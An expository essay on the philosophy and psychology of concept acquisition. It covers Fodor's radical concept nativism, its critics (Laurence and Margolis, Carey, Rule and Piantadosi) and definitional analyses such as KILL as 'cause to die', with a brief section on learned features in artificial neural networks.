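# Innate primitives and learned building blocks in concept acquisition

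## What does it mean for concepts to be built from primitives?

Concept acquisition is the process by which a mind comes to have concepts. Most cognitive scientists use "concept" to mean a mental representation that is a part of thoughts. Someone who believes that dogs bark uses the same representation of dogs when she wants a dog or fears one. Capitals mark the names of concepts, so DOG is the concept and "dog" is the English word. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether any concepts are innate or all of them come from experience. The modern dispute draws on experiments with infants and animals as well as on philosophy, and much of it concerns the simplest concepts, from which a mind might build all the others. A related question about artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, is whether networks that start from different random settings arrive at the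 same basic features.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three views of what a concept is. It may be a representation, an ability (such as telling cats from other things), or an abstract object, something like the meaning of a word. The entry treats the representational view as the default in cognitive science, partly because that view helps explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts, most of which they have never had before. A finite mind can do this if it builds its thoughts from parts that it reuses.

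### Many concepts from a few

A complex concept has other concepts as parts, as PURPLE ACCORDION contains PURPLE and ACCORDION. A primitive concept has no such parts. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) call a concept primitive if a given mind does not define it using other concepts. Such a concept need not be crude or easy, and a neuroscientist might still find a good deal of machinery underneath it.

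Suppose a learner has two concepts for describing things, SMALL and RED, and three for combining them, AND, OR and NOT. On the table are a small red button, a small blue button, a large red ball and a large blue ball. OR combines two concepts into one that applies to anything at least one of them applies to, so SMALL OR RED applies to everything on the table except the large blue ball. Building "red but not small" takes two steps. NOT turns SMALL into NOT SMALL, which applies to the two balls, and AND combines this with RED to form RED AND (NOT SMALL), which applies only to the large red ball. The arrangement of the parts also matters. NOT (RED AND SMALL) uses the same four concepts but applies to everything except the small red button.

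SMALL and RED divide things into four kinds, and any concept the learner builds from them either includes or excludes each kind. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different concepts. The learner can build all of them with AND, OR and NOT. In general, *n* descriptive primitives divide things into 2ⁿ kinds and yield 2 to the power 2ⁿ concepts. Three primitives give 256 concepts, four give 65,536, and five give more than four billion.

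Other kinds of combination can produce unlimited numbers of concepts. Rule and Piantadosi describe a 1996 model of word learning by Jeffrey Siskind, in which the learner starts with primitives such as CAUSE, GO and UP. The concept LIFT(x, y) is then defined as CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)), which means that x causes y to go up. One expression can also be placed inside another, so CAUSE(w, LIFT(x, y)) means that w causes x to lift y, and this nesting can continue indefinitely. The compositional closure of a set of primitives is the set of all concepts that can be built from them in this way.

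Different stocks of primitives can have the same closure, so one cannot work backwards from the closure to the stock. A second learner might have SMALL but, instead of RED, a primitive MATCHED, which applies to things that are both small and red and to things that are neither. This learner can build RED as (SMALL AND MATCHED) OR (NOT SMALL AND NOT MATCHED). Both learners can therefore form the same sixteen concepts, though they might find different ones easy, since a concept that is one symbol for the first learner can be a long expression for the second.

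### The building blocks model

The usual view is that all complex concepts are composed of primitives and that the primitives are innate. In *Beyond the Building Blocks Model*, the philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2011) named this view the building blocks model and rejected it. They were commenting on *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), in which the psychologist Susan Carey argues that people can learn new primitives, and they agreed with her.

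The model combines two separate claims, one about composition and one about innateness. The claim about composition is hard to deny in its bare form, because complex concepts have parts by definition, and some of those parts presumably have no parts themselves. (How many of our everyday concepts are complex is contested.) But this doesn't settle where the parts come from. RED is a part of RED AND (NOT SMALL) whether the learner was born with RED or learned it. Carey, Margolis and Laurence all accept that people compose concepts, but they deny that every primitive is innate.

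Many people take the innateness of primitives for granted, and the best-known reason is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, and that nobody can frame a hypothesis about a primitive without already having it. In *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), the transcript of a Cognitive Science Society symposium, Fodor remarks that nearly all empiricists from Locke onwards had treated the innateness of primitives as self-evident. However, *On Fodor's Claim that Classical Empiricists and Rationalists Agree on the Innateness of Ideas* (2000) finds that empiricists and rationalists both credited the mind with dispositions to form ideas but meant different things by "innate ideas". If so, they agreed less than Fodor claimed.

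Agreement is easier to document among recent theorists. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) quote the linguist Beth Levin and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who accept Fodor's logic that the primitive mental symbols are the innate ones. Levin and Pinker conclude that research on how word meanings decompose is research on the mind's innate materials. Rule and Piantadosi report that the linguist Ray Jackendoff goes further, and that if something he had called a primitive turned out to be learned, he would withdraw the label and look for a deeper primitive. This policy protects the claim that primitives are innate from any particular discovery, but it also means that no list of primitives drawn up this way can count as evidence for the claim.

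These theorists disagree about which primitives there are. Fodor argued in 1981 that almost no concept expressed by a single word has parts, so POUR, for example, would be primitive and innate, along with CARBURETOR and tens of thousands of others. Pinker thinks this goes much too far. On his view, as Cain explains it in *50,000 Innate Concepts?*, POUR is complex, and only the more basic concepts of physics, geometry and human purpose that go into it are innate. Traditional empiricists hold that the primitives are sensory, so POUR must ultimately be built from concepts of how things look, sound and feel.

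The psychologist Jean Mandler offered another list at the Cognitive Science Society symposium, of about sixteen spatial notions such as CONTAINER, UP and the start of a path. She added that children may not make progress with colours until they are three. If that is right, RED is a poor candidate for a primitive, even though it is a textbook example.

### Innateness and the acquisition base

Here, a trait is innate if its owner has it without having learned it, even if it is not present at birth. Fodor allowed that some innate concepts appear only when an experience triggers them. He distinguished triggering from learning because a trigger causes the concept to appear without supplying evidence for it.

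Dupre (2021), in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, uses a toy example to distinguish input that gives an output its structure from input that only selects an output. Two systems receive strings of letters. One finds a statistical pattern in the string and reproduces it, while the other repeats the first letter. Given "ababab", the pattern-finder produces "ababab" and the repeater produces "aaaaaa". The input causes both outputs, but only the pattern-finder's output takes its structure from the input. The repeater can produce only 26 different outputs, and the input selects one of them. Dupre counts a trait as innate to the extent that one can explain its structure without appeal to information from the environment. On this account innateness comes in degrees, and most real traits will fall between the two extremes.

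Some philosophers would rather drop the word "innate" because it conflates several properties that need not occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recalls the psychologist Knight Dunlap's 1919 complaint about a writer who posited an instinct of pugnacity and inferred that there would always be wars. In *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness*, Griffiths, Machery and Linquist (2008) asked people without biological training to judge realistic scenarios about how birds develop their songs. They argue that the everyday notion of innateness explains both why philosophers' rival definitions sound right and why each runs into trouble. We can still ask whether a given concept is learned, but these problems are a good reason to say which property we mean.

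Both sides of the debate need to assume some innate structure, so its existence cannot be what divides them. *In Defense of Nativism* (Margolis and Laurence) observes that human beings come to know things about their surroundings and rocks do not. Something unlearned has to account for that difference. The book also quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even the behaviourist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

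In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) locate the dispute between empiricists and rationalists in the acquisition base, the unlearned psychological structures from which a learner ultimately acquires every concept. On their account, empiricists hold that the base consists largely of sensory and motor representations and learning mechanisms that work on any subject matter. Rationalists, or nativists, hold that it also contains abstract representations and mechanisms specialised for particular subjects. For example, both sides agree that a baby learns to recognise her grandmother's face. A rationalist might hold that she does this using a system dedicated to faces, while an empiricist might hold that she uses a system that also works for other objects, such as teapots. The two positions are ends of a continuum, and a person can be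 a rationalist about language and an empiricist about cooking.

The acquisition base includes learning mechanisms and biases of attention as well as primitive concepts, so a person's position on rationalism doesn't determine their position on the building blocks model. Hume was an empiricist and Fodor a rationalist, but on the usual reading both held that the primitives are innate. Margolis and Laurence are rationalists who reject the model. They propose an innate, specialised system through which someone learns a new primitive concept when they meet an unfamiliar kind of animal.

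### Innate, fixed, shared

Three questions about the basic stock of primitives are easy to confuse: whether it is innate, whether it is fixed for life, and whether different learners have the same one.

Innate traits need not be fixed. William James thought that most instincts exist to give rise to habits and then fade away. Learning, meanwhile, may be very hard to undo. Indigo buntings learn to navigate by watching the night sky, and Rule and Piantadosi cite evidence that a bird raised in a planetarium with the wrong stars can be permanently disoriented, though what it learned may not be a concept. Shared concepts need not be innate either, since millions of people have the concept PURGATORY and got it from sermons and books. Innate traits can also differ between people, as inherited colour blindness does.

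The confusion is understandable because, on the building blocks model, deciding whether primitives are innate nearly settles the other questions. If nobody can learn a primitive, learning cannot add to the stock, though some primitives may not be triggered until years after birth. And if people have much the same biological endowment, they have much the same primitives. Anyone who gives up the claim that primitives are innate has to work out separately whether the stock changes and whether people end up with the same one.

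### Features in artificial networks

Artificial neural networks can be used to study convergence without innate primitives. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights start as random numbers. During training, the network processes many examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output.

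A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Many researchers take a feature to be a direction in this space that stands for some property of the input. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for redness. A tomato produces the activations (3, 4). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results shows how far this vector points in the red direction, which is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A lime that produces (4, −3) scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Neither neuron alone detects red, since both are also active for the lime.

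Networks have something comparable to an acquisition base. Rule and Piantadosi point out that a network's structure defines the space of possible weight settings in advance, and that training only picks out a setting within it. The learning algorithm is also there from the start. But this base is sparse, and Cain notes in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that people often view connectionism, the approach that models the mind with such networks, as radical empiricism. If a standard network has a direction for redness after training, the network learned it, since nobody installs one beforehand.

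If two networks with different random starting weights both end up with a feature for red, the reason must therefore be something they share, such as their training data, task, architecture or learning algorithm, and not an innate stock of features. Such agreement is direct evidence about whether learners come to share a stock of features. It cannot show that human primitives are innate, because the networks' features are learned. Comparing two finished networks also doesn't show whether further training would change either network's features.

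Comparing primitives across networks takes some care because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The direction (0.6, 0.8) in one network and (0.8, 0.6) in another might stand for the same property. Researchers have to find the directions first, often with a sparse autoencoder (a small additional network trained for the purpose), and then compare what the directions respond to. Matching behaviour is not enough to show that two networks share primitives, because they could sort every button and ball identically while one had a direction for RED and the other had a direction for MATCHED.

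## Can a new primitive concept be learned at all?

Jerry Fodor held for more than thirty years that nobody can learn a primitive concept. His reasoning is easiest to follow for lexical concepts, the ones that single words express:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against evidence.
2. To form the correct hypothesis, a learner must already be able to express what the concept applies to.
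3. If the concept is primitive, the learner can express this only by using the concept itself.
4. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.
5. Most lexical concepts are primitive.
6. Any concept that people have without having learned it is innate.
7. So most lexical concepts are innate.

Fodor's illustration, which Laurence and Margolis retell, is a standard psychology experiment. An experimenter makes up the word "flurg" and shows a subject cards with coloured shapes, and the subject guesses which cards are flurg. Suppose "flurg" means green. She might first guess that flurg things are circles, give that up when a red circle turns out not to be flurg, and eventually settle on green. She has learned what "flurg" means, but she needed the concept GREEN to consider the correct hypothesis and to notice that the cards supporting it were green. If "flurg" had meant "green or triangular", she could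 have put the concept together from GREEN, OR and TRIANGULAR during the experiment, so there is a better case that she learned that concept.

The conclusion is extreme. Laurence and Margolis point out that a normal adult knows at least 60,000 words, which would mean at least 60,000 innate concepts. The number would have to be far higher, since people can also learn words from other languages and words that nobody has coined yet.

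### How the argument changed

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor was mainly concerned with expressive power, the range of thoughts that a mind's stock of concepts allows. Rule and Piantadosi explain his point with a learner who assigns a probability to each hypothesis she can build. Evidence shifts probability among these hypotheses, but it cannot add one that she had no way to build. Similarly, no program written in Python can expand what Python can express. Fodor concluded that what psychologists call concept learning is "belief fixation", in which people work out which of the concepts available to them fits the evidence, and that a mind's expressive power must therefore be innate. This alone doesn't make CARBURETOR innate, because a small stock of primitives might be enough to build it.

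Fodor took that further step in 1981. Attempts to define ordinary words had failed, and he concluded from this that most lexical concepts are primitive. He still left some room for learning. He suggested that a complex concept might at first be available only for use in hypotheses, and become available to reasoning and memory once the evidence has confirmed it. He ended the paper by admitting that he was not convinced himself.

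By 2005 Fodor thought he had been too generous about which concepts can be learned. He told the Cognitive Science Society symposium that anyone who can think about a property already has the concept of it. To learn BACHELOR, a person would have to confirm that it is the concept of an unmarried man. That requires thinking about being an unmarried man, so she would already have the concept. In his 2008 book *LOT 2*, he applied the same reasoning to GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and concluded that nobody can learn any concept, primitive or complex.

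However, he had also stopped inferring that unlearned concepts are innate. At the symposium he said that people might acquire concepts by processes other than learning, such as imprinting or triggering. So his claim about learning was stronger in the last version than in the earlier ones, but his claim about innateness was weaker.

### Why triggering is not learning

Fodor does not count triggering as learning, because a trigger supplies no evidence. He thinks learning has to be rational, meaning that the learner's experience supports what she ends up with. Encounters with cows can teach someone what COW applies to because they are evidence about cows. If a pill or a blow to the head somehow gave her the same concept, the cause would explain why she had it but would not be a reason for it. Triggering differs from these accidents in that the organism's biology determines which experiences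 release which concepts, but Fodor thinks the trigger, like the pill or the blow, need not have anything to do with the concept's content.

Fodor himself recognised that if triggers can be arbitrary, it is hard to explain why people get DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from giraffes. In 1998 he answered that being a doorknob partly consists in being the sort of thing from which human minds get DOORKNOB. Laurence and Margolis find this ingenious but unnecessary, because doorknobs are a good source of information about doorknobs, and a mind that can extract that information will form the right concept.

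It is also unclear why triggering would need an innate concept. In *No More Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, Japola-DesVergnes (2013) objects that Fodor never justifies his claim that a concept must be "there, genetically specified, waiting to be triggered". An innate mechanism might produce RED in response to red things without already containing RED, and Fodor conceded in the same 1998 book that only the senses need to be innate for someone to acquire RED. If so, unlearned concepts need not be innate, and the argument for radical concept nativism fails at that step even if nobody can learn a primitive concept.

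In 2008 Fodor proposed that people acquire concepts in two stages. They first learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of what doorknobs, for example, tend to be like, and the brain then turns the stereotype into a concept by a process that has no psychological description. Margolis and Laurence (2011) reply in *Learning Matters* that if learning always means testing hypotheses, and testing a hypothesis always requires already having the thing to be learned, then people cannot learn stereotypes either. If people can learn stereotypes in some other way, Fodor has given no reason why they could not learn concepts that way too. This dilemma is hard for Fodor to escape, because his 2008 argument covers complex representations as well as simple ones.

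Cultural differences in concepts are another difficulty. Medieval Europeans understood illness in terms of humours, bodily fluids that had to stay in balance. Their descendants have the same kinds of bodies and illnesses but different concepts. Fodor could answer that the two groups learned different stereotypes. Margolis and Laurence reply that speakers of different languages largely agree on the best examples of basic colours but draw colour boundaries in different places. It is hard to see how a brain process that ignores meaning could pick up a local convention.

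### Does learning require hypotheses?

Some philosophers rejected Fodor's conclusion without saying where the argument went wrong. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated carburettors, and Patricia Churchland took the conclusion to discredit the idea that people think in a language-like code. Laurence and Margolis compare the argument to Zeno's paradoxes of motion, where everyone knows that people can cross a room but it still takes work to find the mistake in the reasoning.

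The claim that learning means testing hypotheses is an obvious one to challenge. Mandler told the Cognitive Science Society symposium that newborns have no concepts with which to frame a hypothesis. She thinks they find patterns in what they see and redescribe those patterns in a simpler form. Adults also seem to learn without testing anything. They can form the concept BLACK SWAN as soon as they first see one, or a concept of a recipe from hearing a friend describe a pasta sauce.

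These examples don't help with primitives, because BLACK SWAN is built from concepts the learner already had. Laurence and Margolis show that Fodor's argument works without mentioning hypotheses. Suppose that every concept is either innate or built from other concepts. If lexical concepts have no parts, they aren't built from other concepts, so they are innate. A critic who accepts that they have no parts needs to describe a process that produces a concept without assembling it from others or activating one that was already there.

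The claim that hypothesis testing is circular is weaker than it looks, at least for complex concepts. Margolis and Laurence describe a dancer who watches her classmates perform Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight figures. She corrects her idea of the sequence each time she watches, until she realises that she has left out only the "casting up" before the final turn. She now has all the evidence she needs, but she hasn't yet put the whole sequence together in her mind. She does that next, so she has her reasons for accepting the concept before she has the concept. A less confident dancer might form the full concept and then watch again to check it, in which case she would acquire the concept partway through a longer learning process. Either case answers Fodor's claim that learning a complex concept is impossible in principle.

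### How a child might learn ZEBRA

To explain how someone acquires a primitive concept, we need to know what makes it a concept of one thing and not another. Laurence and Margolis borrow Fodor's own theory, on which ZEBRA is about zebras because zebras reliably cause people to use it. The problem is that other things can cause people to use a concept by mistake. Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, gives the example of a crumpled bag that looks like a cat at night. Such bags reliably cause people to think CAT, so the theory has to explain why CAT doesn't mean "cat or crumpled bag". Fodor's answer, which he called asymmetric dependence, is that bags cause CAT thoughts only because cats do, whereas cats would still cause them if bags did not.

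On this theory, having the concept CAT does not require any particular belief about cats. Margolis compares a concept to a file whose label depends on its connection to things in the world, not on the notes inside. Something must maintain that connection, and he calls it a sustaining mechanism. A physicist's theories and instruments connect her concept PROTON to protons. People who cannot tell elms from beeches can rely on experts who can.

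Laurence and Margolis propose another mechanism for learning animal concepts. A child has an innate system for learning about natural kinds, which contains a template for new concepts. When she meets a zebra, its self-propelled movement or an unfamiliar noun prompts the system to create a new mental symbol. The template gives this symbol slots for information about how the animal looks, moves and sounds. She fills in the shape first, and then details such as the stripes. This information makes up a perceptual syndrome, a set of observable properties that usually indicates the kind.

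The syndrome leads her to apply the symbol to other zebras, and sometimes to a horse by mistake. The template also includes an essentialist disposition, a tendency to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. This disposition makes her withdraw the symbol if she finds out that the animal was a horse. The link from horses to the symbol therefore depends on the link from zebras, not the other way round, as Fodor's theory requires for the symbol to mean zebra.

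The result is a primitive concept. STRIPED is not a part of ZEBRA, and the child could stop believing that zebras have stripes and still have the same concept. ZEBRA was not innate either, since the same template would have produced GIRAFFE if she had met a giraffe. Margolis and Laurence note that the process doesn't require language.

Laurence and Margolis cite several studies of children in support of the model. Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke showed two-and-a-half-year-olds a T-shaped piece of brass pipe and called it "my blicket". When asked for the blicket among new items, the children strongly preferred a T made of another material to fragments of the original material. Barbara Landau and her colleagues found that three-year-olds who had seen a "dax" accepted 95% of same-shaped objects as daxes, but also 60% of differently shaped ones. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked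 four- and five-year-olds what would happen if a dog lost its insides or its fur. The children were more likely to say that losing the insides would change what the dog was or could do.

This is good evidence for the ingredients of the model, though the preference for shape is far from absolute. It is not direct evidence that children combine the ingredients as the model requires. The children in these studies were also old enough to have many concepts already.

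Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, accepts that someone could learn a primitive concept in this way but doubts that children do, because one thing can belong to several kinds with different essences. A dog is a canine, like a wolf or a fox, but also a domestic animal with a particular history among humans. A child who assumes that dogs share a hidden nature still needs to know which nature is relevant. Similarly, Cain argues that a laboratory liquid chemically identical to milk would not be milk, because milk has to come from an animal that produces it for its young. Cain's objection is a serious problem for explaining how children end up with the same concepts as adults. It is less of a problem for the claim that primitives are learnable, since a child whose concept covered wolves as well as dogs could still have learned a new primitive.

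### Learning about a ritual

Not every new concept fits a template. Margolis and Laurence suggest that someone who encounters an unfamiliar ritual might create new mental symbols for it and its parts, which they call accretion points, and then attach information to them. As the information builds up, each symbol takes on a particular role in her reasoning, which can help give it meaning. The information doesn't have to be a definition, and she can later discover that some of it was false.

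If a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, people can learn a group of concepts together even when they could not have defined any of them beforehand. This idea comes from the philosopher Ned Block's account of learning physics. Block met "energy", "momentum", "mass" and other terms all at once, and nobody defined them in words he already knew. He learned how the terms related to one another and how to use them to get the right numbers.

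The difficulty is to say which relations matter. If they all do, then a person's concepts change whenever her beliefs change, and two people with different beliefs never share a concept. If only some do, we need a principled way to choose them, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The accretion point model is therefore less complete than the template model. Neither model is meant to cover concepts that take years of schooling. For those, Margolis and Laurence accept Carey's account of bootstrapping, in which learners gradually give meaning to symbols they have memorised.

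### Learned or merely acquired?

Fodor replied to the template model in 2008. He agreed that learning a theory about zebras can be enough for a child to acquire ZEBRA, but he denied that she learns the concept. Some ancient Greeks thought that stars were holes in the heavens, and this false theory still enabled them to think about stars. Someone might even acquire a theory of the planets, and the concept PLANET as a result, by being dropped on his head, in which case he would have learned neither.

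Margolis and Laurence answer that Fodor needs to show that learning a concept is impossible, and a few odd cases in which learning doesn't happen can't show this, just as penguins can't show that birds are unable to fly. In the ordinary case, a child gets accurate information about zebras from zebras. Fodor also wanted a definition of learning that would cover this case. Margolis and Laurence don't offer one, and remark that it would be strange for Fodor to insist on it, since he thought that hardly any words have definitions. They do list some typical features of learning: the mind changes in response to the environment, the change happens through a mechanism whose function is to respond in this way, and the content of the result is related to the content of the experience. The zebra case has all of them, while the blow to the head has only the first.

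One could still refuse to call the process learning, but it would not be triggering either, because before the child met a zebra, nothing in her mind was specifically about zebras, and the concept she acquired depended on what zebras are like. Laurence and Margolis are rationalists, but in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024) they reject Fodor's claim that nobody can learn a new concept.

A defender of Fodor can instead say that the child's mind could express ZEBRA all along. The philosopher Georges Rey makes a similar reply to Carey. He accepts that learning can increase the expressive power a person actually uses, but thinks the underlying power was there from the start and only had to become manifest.

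### Could a mind have nothing left to gain?

Rule and Piantadosi accept a version of this idea but argue that it does little to support Fodor's position. They start from Alan Turing's work on universal computation. A universal system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Such systems can be very simple. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white squares that changes according to eight rules. Turing modeled his own machines on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Rule and Piantadosi argue that people must be universal too, since they can learn to use universal systems and reason about them.

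If concepts are computations, an unlimited mind with universal primitives could already express every possible concept, so nothing, including learning, could increase its expressive power. Fodor treated an increase in expressive power as the test of real concept learning, but such a mind could never pass this test, however much it learned.

Because real minds have limits, learning can let them form thoughts they couldn't form before. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once and has the primitives A, B, C, D, E and F. It can't form ABCDEF directly, but it can name ABC X and DEF Y, then express the same thing as XY. Psychologists call this chunking. A string of five such names can stand for fifteen primitives, and the mind can name that string in turn. Fodor knew that memory limits what people can think, but he considered such limits theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi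 reply that people always learn under these limits, so a theory of human learning must include them.

The universality argument depends on the assumption that a concept is just a computation. On Fodor's causal theory, a symbol means zebra because of its connection to zebras. A mind might be able to run every possible program before any of its symbols had that connection. It would then still have a concept to learn, even in principle, and the template model describes how it could learn it. Rule and Piantadosi try to stay neutral about what gives concepts their content, so they leave this possibility open.

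### Parts that are not concepts

Rule and Piantadosi next dispute the claim that a learner can express a primitive concept only by using that concept. A letter stored on a computer is made of bits, even though it contains no simpler letters. DOG might likewise be made of simpler computations without containing other concepts. They argue that DOG must have some internal structure, because otherwise the mind could not distinguish it from CAT. A learner could then build candidates for DOG from these simpler parts without already having DOG.

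This is a gap in Fodor's 1981 argument. However, the mathematics shows only that one can describe any concept as a combination of simpler computations, not that human minds build their concepts this way. Rule and Piantadosi think minds probably do, but they leave it to experiments to identify the parts. They also concede that hidden structure doesn't answer Fodor's 2008 argument, which applies to complex concepts as well. They answer that argument with a new account of what it means to have a concept.

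### Having a concept to some degree

Fodor assumed that a person either has a concept or lacks it. Rule and Piantadosi think that possession comes in degrees, and they measure it in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and let R(c) be the information that a particular learner must still extract from the environment in order to select c. Then:

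Degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*. The book has about 489,000 characters, and because English is partly predictable, they estimate that it contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist must supply nearly all of it. Another program has an unlabelled button for each of the nineteen chapters, so the user supplies only their order. Choosing one of the 19! (19 × 18 × … × 1) possible orders takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits. A third program has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, and a fourth has one button for the whole text.

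| Program | Bits the user must supply, R | Degree of possession, T − R | Share of the text's information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | about 0 | about 0% |
| One button per sentence | about 52,393 | about 534,607 | 91% |
| One button per chapter | about 57 | about 586,943 | 99.99% |
| One button for the book | almost 0 | almost 587,000 | almost 100% |

Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94% for the sentence program, but 36,316 is the natural logarithm of 4,850!. The value in bits is the base-2 logarithm, about 52,393. The correction doesn't affect their argument. All four programs have a keyboard and can produce any text, so they have the same expressive power, but they contain very different amounts of *The Hobbit*.

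The same distinction applies to concepts. Someone who has never heard of carburetors might be able to build CARBURETOR from universal primitives, but nearly all the information would have to come from outside, perhaps from a class on car repair, so she possesses the concept to a degree close to zero. The system indigo buntings use to learn to navigate by the stars could not form CARBURETOR whatever information it received, so R is infinite. Rule and Piantadosi call this anti-possession. They suggest that people have a mild form of it for RELATIVITY, because our ordinary ideas of space and time make it harder to learn than its content alone would.

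On this measure, belief fixation can also be a way of coming to have a concept more fully. Suppose a learner gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,024. Picking it out takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If evidence raises the probability to 1 in 2, picking it out takes one bit. R has fallen by nine bits, so her degree of possession has risen by nine. Fodor said that testing a hypothesis requires a concept the learner already has, but on this account she may have had it only very slightly before the test.

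Nobody has measured T for a real human concept, and its value would depend partly on the code used to describe the concept. Mathematicians have shown that switching between suitable codes changes the total by no more than a fixed amount, but for a simple concept that amount could be larger than the total itself. For now, the formula is more useful for stating the disagreement precisely than as a practical tool for psychologists.

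### Was the power innate after all?

Rule and Piantadosi concede that learning cannot give a mind its most basic expressive power, so Fodor's 1975 conclusion survives in that respect. But it is much weaker than it sounds, because an ordinary keyboard has the power to produce *The Hobbit* in the same sense. If having a concept only means being able to develop it, then everyone has every concept they will ever use from birth, and even the strictest empiricist could agree. Carey calls this way of talking "unproblematic, but empty".

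Radical concept nativism also requires the information that distinguishes CARBURETOR from other concepts to be in the mind before the person learns anything about engines. Fodor's argument doesn't establish this, and the claim is false if people have to get most of that information from outside the mind. Rule and Piantadosi therefore have a good answer to radical concept nativism, even though they accept that the underlying capacity is innate.

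Their view is less of a threat to the building blocks model. It replaces innate concepts with innate computations, which a defender of the model could accept as the same account at a lower level. The template model challenges the building blocks model more directly, because its symbol for zebras gets its meaning from zebras and not from the meanings of any parts.

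## Can ordinary concepts be analysed into a small stock of primitives?

Much evidence also indicates that people don't treat category membership as a matter of meeting conditions. They are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and they make fewer mistakes about robins. *Concepts Don't Work That Way* recounts a 1978 study in which McCloskey and Glucksberg asked the same people more than once whether, for example, an olive is a fruit, and found that they changed some of their answers. Psychologists took such results to favour prototype theory, which holds that a concept lists features its members tend to have.

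Fodor's argument that CARBURETOR is innate depends on his view that nobody could define it in simpler terms. If people build their everyday concepts from a few dozen primitives, a defender of innate primitives has to account for only those few dozen. Philosophers have tried to analyse concepts into simpler ones since antiquity, and one group of linguists has published what it regards as a complete list of the primitives.

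### Concepts as definitions

The classical theory holds that most concepts expressed by single words are definitions. The parts of a concept set conditions, and the concept applies to whatever meets all of them. The stock example is BACHELOR, whose parts are UNMARRIED and MAN. In a 2003 survey, Margolis and Laurence describe how the theory uses these parts to explain both categorisation and learning. To decide whether Bob is a bachelor, you check whether he is unmarried and whether he is a man. Learning reverses this process. A child who already has UNMARRIED and MAN notices that the people her parents call bachelors are all unmarried men, and she combines the two concepts.

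Good definitions are hard to find. The Pope is an unmarried man, but most people hesitate to call him a bachelor. Philosophers defined KNOWLEDGE as JUSTIFIED TRUE BELIEF until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a version that Margolis and Laurence retell, Henry turns on the television, sees McEnroe beat Connors in the Wimbledon final, and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. The broadcast is a recording of last year's final, but McEnroe has just beaten Connors in this year's final too. Henry's belief is true and justified, but few people would say he knows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still don't agree on a replacement definition after dozens of papers.

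Definitions also make it hard to explain how people can be ignorant about the things they think about. Many people once believed that bubonic plague was a punishment for sin and had no idea that bacteria caused it. They still had the concept PLAGUE, since otherwise they could not have disagreed with anyone about its cause. Fodor eventually concluded that having one concept never requires having any other, a 1998 principle that Stainton and Viger (2000) report in *Review of Concepts*.

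A defender of the classical theory can answer that people have definitions in their heads but can't state them, just as they follow rules of grammar they can't state. This is reasonable, but it means the evidence has to come from somewhere other than introspection.

### KILL and LIFT

Verbs looked like good candidates for analysis. In the 1960s and 1970s, many linguists took "kill" to mean "cause to die". On this analysis, the concept DIE is part of KILL, which explains why "John killed Mary" entails that Mary died.

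The inference from "kill" to "cause to die" doesn't work in reverse. The philosopher Jerrold Katz imagined a gunsmith who repairs a sheriff's revolver badly. The gun fails in a gunfight, and an outlaw shoots the sheriff dead. The gunsmith caused the sheriff to die but didn't kill him. In 1970, Fodor added a problem about timing. You can cause someone to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, but it is odd to say that you killed him on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday. "Cause to die" describes two events, which can have different dates, while "kill" seems to describe only one.

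LIFT has similar problems. In Siskind's model, to lift something is to cause it to go up. A child who lets go of a helium balloon causes it to go up, and so does a dog that startles a pigeon, but neither lifts anything. The analysis also fails to distinguish LIFT from HOIST or LAUNCH. Still, its parts seem to be necessary, because, as Piantadosi (2020) points out in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, you can't think that x lifted y without also thinking that x caused y to go up.

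One could add that the causing has to be direct. That handles the gunsmith and the balloon, but we then have to explain "direct" without saying "the way a killer causes a death". For some concepts it is even harder to say what to add. Everything blue is coloured, but Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) argue in *Against definitions* that BLUE cannot be defined as COLOURED plus something else, because only BLUE itself would complete the definition. They suggest that BLUE has no parts and that people separately know a rule, which philosophers call a meaning postulate, that whatever is blue is coloured.

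### Looking for definitions in the laboratory

If concepts have hidden parts, using a concept with more parts might take more effort. In 1975 Janet Fodor, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett tested this with negation, which slows people down. If BACHELOR contains NOT MARRIED, arguments about bachelors should be about as hard to follow as arguments about men who are not married. People found the arguments about bachelors easier. Margolis and Laurence describe a similar prediction that CONVINCE, which the classical theory analyses as CAUSE TO BELIEVE, should be harder to process than BELIEVE. They report that no experiment had shown such a difference.

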